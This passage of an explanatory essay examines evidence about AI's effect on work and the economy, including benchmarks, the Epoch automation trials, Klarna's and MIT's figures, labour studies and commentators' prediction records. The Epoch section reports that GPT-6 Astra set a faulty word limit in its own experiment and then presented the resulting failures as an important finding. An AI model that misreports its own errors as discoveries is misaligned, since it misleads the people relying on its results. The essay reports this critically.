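An enthusiast who writes that "AI makes researchers 1.8 times faster" has assumed, without saying so, that Opus 4.6 made no difference to their speed. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.9 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would make them about 1.6 times as fast as they would be without AI.

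The ratio might also be much smaller, or larger, on another task. Timing the program is enough to check the result here, and AI has improved fastest on work that is this easy to check. Even on this task, the ratio could differ at another level of performance, because 1.8 is the speedup in reaching the result that Opus 4.6 users had after eight hours.

METR ran the pilot mainly to try out the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. The same design could be repeated with each new model, on several tasks that the participants didn't choose. This would show whether newer models keep making people faster, even if hardly anyone is still willing to work without AI. Measuring the total uplift would still require some people to work without AI, and METR's experience suggests that they would have to be well paid.

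## Judging claims about whole jobs and the economy

METR's pilot timed people on a single program. Supporting a claim about jobs or the economy with a result like that requires several more facts, which people on both sides often leave out.

### From a task to a job to an economy

Suppose AI makes an accountant three times as fast at tasks that fill 24 hours of a 40-hour week. Those tasks now take 8 hours and the rest still take 16, so the week's work takes 24 hours, a saving of 40%. In general:

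speed multiple for the job = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of working time that AI affects and k is the speed multiple on those tasks. The accountant is 1.67 times as fast overall, not three times. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would still take 16 hours, so the accountant could be at most 2.5 times as fast overall.

Suppose jobs like this make up 20% of all paid work, and 30% of the people in them use AI this way. The saving across the economy is then 20% × 30% × 40%, or 2.4%. This is a rough estimate, because cheaper accounts may lead clients to buy more of them, and AI may create work that nobody did before. The saving on the task also doesn't show whether the accountant's employer will use the spare hours to take on more clients or will employ fewer accountants.

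Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, is careful about the first of these steps. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called Anthropic's new model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He pointed out that this definition excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

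| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence people often cite instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do this task | Finished work, judged by the standard an employer would use | A benchmark score, or unchanged employment |
| AI can do this job | Results for all the job's tasks, including the ones nobody wrote down | Success at some of the tasks |
| AI is changing the economy | Output, hours and employment, compared with what would have happened without AI | Investment in AI, or the number of users |

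Researchers can test a model on tasks within days, but employment figures take months or years to show a change. Enthusiasts who want to discuss jobs now therefore tend to cite tests of tasks, while sceptics can cite employment figures that haven't changed yet.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tried to test AI on real work by an employer's standard. In February its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own tasks, and the agents failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed repeating such tests regularly, because conventional benchmarks kept having the same problems.

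Epoch ran the larger test in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work, such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch's staff marked the results against lists of requirements they would expect an employee to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

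Some of the faults were serious. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

In November Epoch tested six models again, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. The result would have been the same whether the leading models' average had stayed at 65% or risen to 90%, so it doesn't show that the new models were no better.

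### Two thirds done, and nothing finished

An enthusiast who said that AI already does two thirds of Epoch's work would be exaggerating, and so would a sceptic who said that it can't do any of it. The sceptic's claim is closer to what Epoch measured.

Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean doing 65% of the work, measured by time or difficulty, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into runnable experiments. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports the same pattern in scientific work, where an agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps but still failed the whole task.

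An invented rubric of 20 requirements, all essential, helps show how a model can average 65% without finishing any piece of work. The table assumes that meeting one requirement doesn't change a model's chance of meeting the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Most of the improvement in the first column adds almost no finished work, and then a few more points add a lot. Real faults tend to cluster, so some outputs would pass earlier than the table suggests. Even so, a model could improve steadily for years without benefiting an employer who only wants finished work, and then become useful quite suddenly.

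Most employers can also use unfinished work. For example, repairing AI code that nobody would merge could still be faster than writing it by hand. But this may not save time if the faults are hard to find. A reader who trusted Astra's account of its pilot experiment could have spent days following up an apparent discovery that was caused by a wrong setting.

The sceptic's "none" also depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept in the test. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If the task had been included, the result would have been roughly one in twelve. The same kind of filtering lowered the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

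### Agents' Last Exam: from "three out of four" to 59.3%

In June 2026, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger collection of professional tasks, with 1,490 from 55 fields of work. Experts supplied most of them from projects they had completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. An agent gets a computer with the right software, and a program compares its output with a hidden reference answer.

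The press coverage was gloomy. PYMNTS based the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) on a 26.2% success rate for the best system, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that models scored below 25%. Then in September OpenAI listed a result of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. A reader who compared 26.2% with 59.3% would conclude that agents had more than doubled their success rate in one summer.

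The numbers measure different things. The 26.2% is a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent earned full marks. The 59.3% is an average score, which gives partial credit. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists both for each model, and Astra has a pass rate of 34.2% and an average score of 59.3%. OpenAI's figure for its previous model, 53.6%, is also an average score. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the university centre that leads the benchmark, lists the 53.6% beside a pass rate of 30.6%.

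On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.5 has a pass rate of 26.6% and an average score of 47.9%. The real improvement was therefore from 26.6% to 34.2% in pass rate, or from 47.9% to 59.3% in average score. The failure rate fell from about three in four to about two in three. The College Fix's headline has the opposite problem, because a reader who looked up GPT-5.5's "score" would find a number nearly twice as high as the one it reported.

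Astra's average score of 59.3% doesn't mean that it got more than halfway through a typical task. It scored 100% on the 34.2% of tasks it passed, so its average on the rest was (59.3 − 34.2) ÷ 65.8, or about 38%. Many tasks also give no credit unless the agent meets a certain condition, such as producing a machine tool path with no collisions.

Changing the set of tasks moves the result even more than changing the measure. All the figures in this table are for GPT-6 Astra.

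| Set of tasks | Full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tier, 67 tasks | 52.2% | 82.3% |
| Tier covering all 55 fields, 55 tasks | 30.9% | 51.8% |
| Hardest tier, 38 tasks | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| All the public tasks in the original version, 152 tasks | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Version 1.1, 122 tasks | 42.6% | 73.1% |

An enthusiast could truthfully report 82.3% and a sceptic 10.5%. Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier as work on which most agents pass nothing, so the low scores there are partly a result of how the tier was defined, too. The last two rows show the same model tested on different sets of tasks, but a reader who missed this could mistake the eight-point difference for progress. Those later results come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. GPT-6.2 Astra has since passed 47.5% of version 1.1, so the best agents still fail slightly more than half of the newer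 set.

Full marks is a demanding standard, and a second expert might miss it too, just as maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of the human code. But the organisers accepted only tasks with a checkable result. For example, they would accept a task to reproduce an existing game but refuse "Design an RPG game with monsters". A lot of professional work resembles the refused kind, on which AI has generally done worse.

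The failures can still be cheap enough to tolerate. Astra's run cost an estimated $1,100, or about $21 for each task it passed. But an employer wouldn't have reference answers like the benchmark's, so it would also have to pay someone to work out which third of the results were right.

### Whole projects are still not whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and people judge the results. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The top model, Claude Fable 5, had not attempted every project. It would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

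The index supports both the claim that AI got "six times better in nine months" and the claim that it "fails five projects out of six". Some people still quote the old best result of 2.5%. A reader did so in a comment under Epoch's article in November, four months after that figure had gone out of date.

The Decoder's headline also relies on two meanings of "job": a single commission and a freelancer's whole occupation. An agent that could complete every commission in the index would put great pressure on freelancers' prices, but that would not show it could do the rest of a freelancer's work, such as finding clients and agreeing on what they want.

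None of these percentages is a share of the economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a benchmark should not try to represent all occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit most from AI. Their benchmark, on which the best model scored 12%, leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That choice makes sense for predicting AI companies' sales, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to what will happen to most workers.

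### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Sceptics have repeated the figure ever since. Some commentators partly blamed the report for a fall in technology shares that week, although Sam Altman had also just said that investors were overexcited about AI.

The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. None of these was a random sample of companies. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended broadly similar tools as the remedy.

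The 5% success rate is a share of organisations, not of pilots. The report said that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes the 80% that never ran one. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four out of five of those that ran a pilot.

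The report defined success as a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed. A company that had saved some money without measuring it could therefore count as a failure, yet according to the report's summary, 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The report also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI accounts for work. Any benefit from those accounts would not have appeared in the results of official pilots.

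The sample was also small. If the 5% described the 52 organisations in the interviews, it would mean two or three of them. For three out of 52, Wilson's method gives a range of about 2% to 16%, which allows only for chance. The report called its figures "directionally accurate" and noted that they came from interviews, not company accounts. A fair summary is that, in the first half of 2025, few of the organisations NANDA spoke to could point to a clear financial benefit from specialised AI tools.

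### Klarna's 700 agents

Enthusiasts also had a favourite company statistic, which came from the Swedish payments company Klarna. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve its profits by an estimated $40 million that year.

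Like the 95% claim, Klarna's announcement doesn't establish how much the business gained. Klarna chose the case, the measure and the month, and it published a profit estimate for the year before most of the year had passed. Two thirds of the chats may be less than two thirds of the work, because an assistant can take the simple questions and pass the difficult ones to people. If each worked 160 hours a month, 700 agents would have just under three minutes for each chat the assistant handled. That is plausible for simple questions or for agents who handle several chats at once, but not for disputes.

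In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, but it also kept the assistant and went on reporting savings from it. The project didn't necessarily fail, but the reversal shows that the number of conversations was a poor measure of how well the assistant replaced people.

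### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records avoid this kind of selection because they cover people whether or not their employer has anything notable to report. Three studies from 2026 looked at young workers in occupations "exposed" to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could plausibly do.

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. People who quote the 19% tend to leave out that the study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The figure also measures a gap between groups, not jobs lost. If employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and grew by 11% in the others, the gap would be 19%.

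In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Both findings can be true because hiring changes before headcount does. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, where 100 leave and 100 join each year, a 20% fall in hiring reduces the total by only 2% after a year.

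Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Employers may hire fewer beginners for many reasons, including higher interest rates and a weak economy, so comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI helps show whether AI is responsible. If hiring falls equally in both, AI is probably not the main cause.

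The Stanford and French results are harder to explain by a general slowdown, since both show a larger effect where exposure to AI was greater. But exposed jobs also differ from others in other ways. Many are in technology companies, which hired unusually heavily before 2022 and might have cut back anyway. The evidence supports the claim that AI may already be reducing openings for some young people, but not that it is causing mass unemployment.

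Even a proven effect on hiring would be weak evidence that AI can do the work. An employer may stop recruiting because it expects AI to do the work soon, and turn out to be wrong. Stable employment is equally weak evidence that AI can't do the work, because employees who get faster by using AI may produce more.

### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Its samples were designed to represent each country's firms, so they are much better evidence than NANDA's conference audiences. About 70% of firms used AI. More than 80% said it had made no difference to their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

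A sceptic can quote the 80% and an enthusiast can quote the 70%, but neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They also estimated its effect from memory. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt such estimates, although an executive can at least consult the firm's accounts.

### Slow adoption or overstated ability

Benchmark scores have improved much faster than these economic figures. One explanation, offered by the normal-technology view, is that AI can already do a good deal of valuable work, but firms need time to reorganise, train staff and connect their data. American factories had electric motors by the 1890s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors.

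The other explanation is that people overstate AI's ability because benchmarks omit much of what makes real work hard. Sun and colleagues call the gap largely an evaluation problem, and Hong and colleagues suggest that economic effects lag because 65% isn't good enough. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Observation | If adoption is slow | If ability is overstated |
|---|---|---|
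| Outsiders test AI on complete pieces of work | It meets the employer's standard on most of them | It often falls short |
| A firm reorganises its work around AI | It gains a lot with today's models | It gains little, because people must repair the output |
| Firms keep the same model for five years | The benefits go on growing | The benefits soon level off |
| A much better model comes out | Little changes at first | Firms already using AI benefit quickly |

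Epoch's experience favours the second explanation for work that AI does alone. The company is keen to use AI, faces fewer legal constraints than a bank or hospital, and gave the models everything a new employee would have, but they still fell short. When a model became good enough at basic charts, Epoch soon began automating that step. A large insurer might take years to do the same, so slow adoption could still delay the effects once models can do the work.

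It is not always clear whether an agent failed because of the model or because of how a firm adopted it. Sun and colleagues examined the tasks that one Claude agent failed and attributed about three quarters of the failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they took as a lack of specialist knowledge. Some of that is a weakness of the model, but a firm might avoid some of the failures by writing down its methods for the agent, which is part of adoption.

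Rising use is not enough to settle these claims either. Stewart (2026) reports in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But someone can use a chatbot every day while their employer organises work as before, just as a factory owner could install an electric motor and leave the machines where they were.

The figures also cover different generations of AI. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey described three years when most firms had chatbots at best, while the agents that pass nearly half of the newer Agents' Last Exam came out in the autumn of 2026. If the lag arose mainly because AI's abilities were overstated, firms that already use AI heavily should report clearly larger gains within a year or so of getting those agents. If they don't, either the new agents still fall short on real work or the firms have yet to reorganise around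 them. Outside tests of complete work would help to show which.

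## Judging a commentator's record of predictions

Firms will need a year or more to show whether the newest agents are worth using, so readers often rely on commentators who have been right before. That makes sense if someone recorded all of a commentator's predictions before the outcomes were known and then counted every one. Few of the records people cite in arguments about AI were made that way.

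### How a record gets made

People remember a striking prediction that came true and forget the others. If 1,000 commentators each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right and would look like experts to an interviewer choosing whom to invite.

Collections of failures have the opposite bias. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it would make any group of forecasters look unreliable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes, and found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true. But it covers the "loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. All five settled forecasts were about AI achieving something soon, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of sceptics' forecasts.

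Some forecasters keep moving the dates of their predictions. Pieraccini recalls a list, compiled in 2005, of Bill Gates's predictions that speech recognition would become mainstream, variously by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accused him of quietly pushing back the date.

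Forecasters who were wrong also go unnoticed, because they have little reason to mention their mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made this complaint about sceptics in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said that many people who had dismissed AGI as science fiction for years now accept that it may happen in the 2030s. He also granted that some enthusiasts, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected it too soon.

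The remedy is to go back to the original words and ask what had happened by the original deadline.

### Simon and Amodei

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, and Deep Blue did not win its match against Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but no machine had come close by 1985.

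Both forecasts were wrong as worded. The best defence of the chess forecast is that it got only the date wrong, since the computer took 39 years instead of ten. That defence is fair on the question of whether machines could ever play chess well, which many people doubted in 1958, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the date. The 1965 forecast was still unfulfilled four decades after its deadline.

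In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss. That October, Amodei defended the prediction, saying it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

Amodei's original statement was about code in general. If he meant all the code programmers produce, it was wrong by a wide margin in September 2025. If he meant Anthropic's code, outsiders could not check it. AI has since come to write most of the production code at Google DeepMind, so he may have been early about the leading companies, but that doesn't make his six-month forecast correct.

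### Marcus and a bet on slower progress

Gary Marcus published his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, is the technique behind nearly all current AI. The essay opens with a failed forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist.

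His own forecast is harder to score because the title is much stronger than the text. The title states flatly that progress is stopping, but in the text Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" (scaling means making models larger and training them on more data) and that we were "perhaps" near the point of diminishing returns. As a forecast about deep learning, the title was wrong, since GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than anything available in 2022. The sentence in the text is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline and is hedged with "may" and "perhaps".

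Marcus has defended the essay several times. In *Two years later*, published in 2024, he went through it line by line and marked most of the lines "still true". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He said he would have softened the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them. But many of the lines he graded described AI in 2022 or expressed doubt, and such lines are easy to get right.

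The following year, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus wrote that a key claim of the essay was that "pure scaling" would not lead to AGI. He argued that newer models supported this claim because they depended on additional techniques, such as spending longer on each answer. He admitted that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

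This defence is partly sound. The 2022 essay attacked the argument from scaling and urged researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as explicit rules. But "pure scaling" is much narrower than "deep learning". The reasoning models that came later are still neural networks trained by deep learning, so a limit on pure scaling was not a wall for deep learning as a whole.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a sceptical forecast that is much easier to score. In 2022 they published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed things they thought AI would mostly not be able to do in the next few years. According to a later forecasting question, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of the listed events had happened by 1 January 2026. The list included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark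 of competition problems, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away.

Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet, and both conceded well before the deadline. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on the MATH benchmark in 2024, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Forecast | Original deadline | Result on the original wording | Defence |
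|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer will be chess champion | 1968 | Missed by 29 years | Right event, wrong date |
| Simon: machines will do any human work | 1985 | Missed | Right direction at most |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for code in general | True at some companies |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Title wrong, text too hedged to score | It was about pure scaling and AGI |
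| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one listed event | 1 January 2026 | Lost | None, they conceded |

Five cases can't show which side predicts better, because someone could pick five others that make either side look better. Sceptics have also made correct predictions with deadlines. In 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Marcus publicly offered to bet against him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk never took the bet, and 2025 ended without such an AI.

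### A tournament with the questions fixed in advance

The fairest record available comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting) and 89 experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could not drop forecasts that turned out badly.

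By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
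| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. If AI had not won gold, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

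One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four results that all exceeded expectations are stronger evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI, but they aren't four independent mistakes, because the same improvement in language models produced most of the results.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. If the institute had averaged Brier scores, the gap between 0.95 and 0.84 on the olympiad question would have moved the two averages apart by only 0.003.

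The superforecasters did better than the experts on some other questions because they expected less change. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected companies to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts were further off.

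The experts and superforecasters in the tournament were not teams of enthusiasts and sceptics, although the result is popularly described as a victory for enthusiasts. Williams cites the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold as a sign that the record on AI's capabilities favours the "crazy AI people" over many of their critics, but he doesn't give the experts' figure or the overall result. His claim is narrower than the popular one and has some support, since the experts on average gave the AI results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But the experts also thought olympiad gold very unlikely.

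Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules tend to do well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

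### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. He described rising excitement and revenue in 2023, American restrictions on selling chips to China, and a shift in 2025 from larger models to systems that run for longer before answering. He expected AI assistants to become established in 2026.

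Some of the story was wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, because he had expected AI to help split the internet into separate political worlds. He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did, and to train agents by having them play the board game Diplomacy. Elsewhere he was too cautious. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, but there were already more.

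*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions that the scenario made for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

A score of 54% is impressive for a detailed story, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong. But the grading was rough, since the grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. Nobody graded a rival scenario from 2021 in the same way, so the score has no baseline. The scenario also became famous partly because it did well, and readers don't know how many similar ones have been forgotten.

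Kokotajlo's group has graded its own later work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year's worth of predicted progress took about 18 months. They could have weighted each prediction equally and reported a median of 84%, but they judged that a worse indicator. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

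Critics who say AI 2027 predicted superhuman AI for 2027 are only partly right. AI 2027 explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2028. But the year is in the title, and the note came seven months after publication.

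### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

A written bet prevents most of this rewording. On 30 December 2024, Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

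Seven of the tasks are:

- following a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so AI must do at least one of these three for him to win, even if it does everything else.

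At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even on average. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so his acceptance reveals little about his confidence, as a note on the bet points out. Both men also promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities, and they are mainly risking their reputations.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, taken before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. The bet has a little over a year to run. Results such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann proof in Lean suggest that AI is close on video games and formal proofs, but neither meets the terms by itself. The suggested test for proofs is 20 successes out of 20 papers from different fields. In September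 2026 Marcus still thought that machines struggled not to make things up and could not write like the best human authors.

The judges have broad discretion, so the two sides may still disagree about what counts as Oscar quality. A newer bet relies on an official statistic. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 if real US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner win $60,000. MacAskill's side breaks even at a 20% chance, so they could think they will probably lose and still find the bet worth taking.

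### The shortened forecasts of November 2026

Kokotajlo's group now expects faster progress than it did in the summer. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident".

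Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

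The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the enthusiasts calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If the 1.7 is right, their model was too cautious, and that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, almost as bad as the superforecasters' score on the olympiad.

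They were right to change their minds in response to surprising evidence, and they published the size of their mistake. But the new dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, which was very uncertain. The group was also somewhat more confident in August, shortly before it sharply revised its forecasts.

### What a good record is worth

Forecasters earn credit for an outcome in proportion to the probability they gave it. The experts put the chance of an AI winning olympiad gold at 8.6% and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%, so the result favours the experts' view of that question by 3.7 to one. This is useful evidence, but a reader with strong reasons to trust the superforecasters could still do so.

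A good record earns a commentator credit mainly on similar questions over similar periods. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so a good record up to 2025 did not show whose fears about 2100 were more credible. Accuracy can also vary by subject. Kokotajlo was much better at predicting how language models would develop than at predicting propaganda or chip factories.

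Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his success should move her towards believing AI 2027, and he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He noted that AI 2027 looked fewer years ahead than his earlier predictions but predicted more technological change, including AI that automates its own development. Each additional step in a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely.

Sceptics who keep answering "not yet" can build up an excellent record that is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year and happens in the tenth. A sceptic who gave it no chance every year has a perfect Brier score of 0 for the first nine years, while a forecaster who correctly said 10% scores 0.01. The forecaster does better only once the tenth year is counted, with an average of 0.09 against the sceptic's 0.10. Collier similarly said that at almost any moment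 in history it was correct to predict that you would not live through an industrial revolution.

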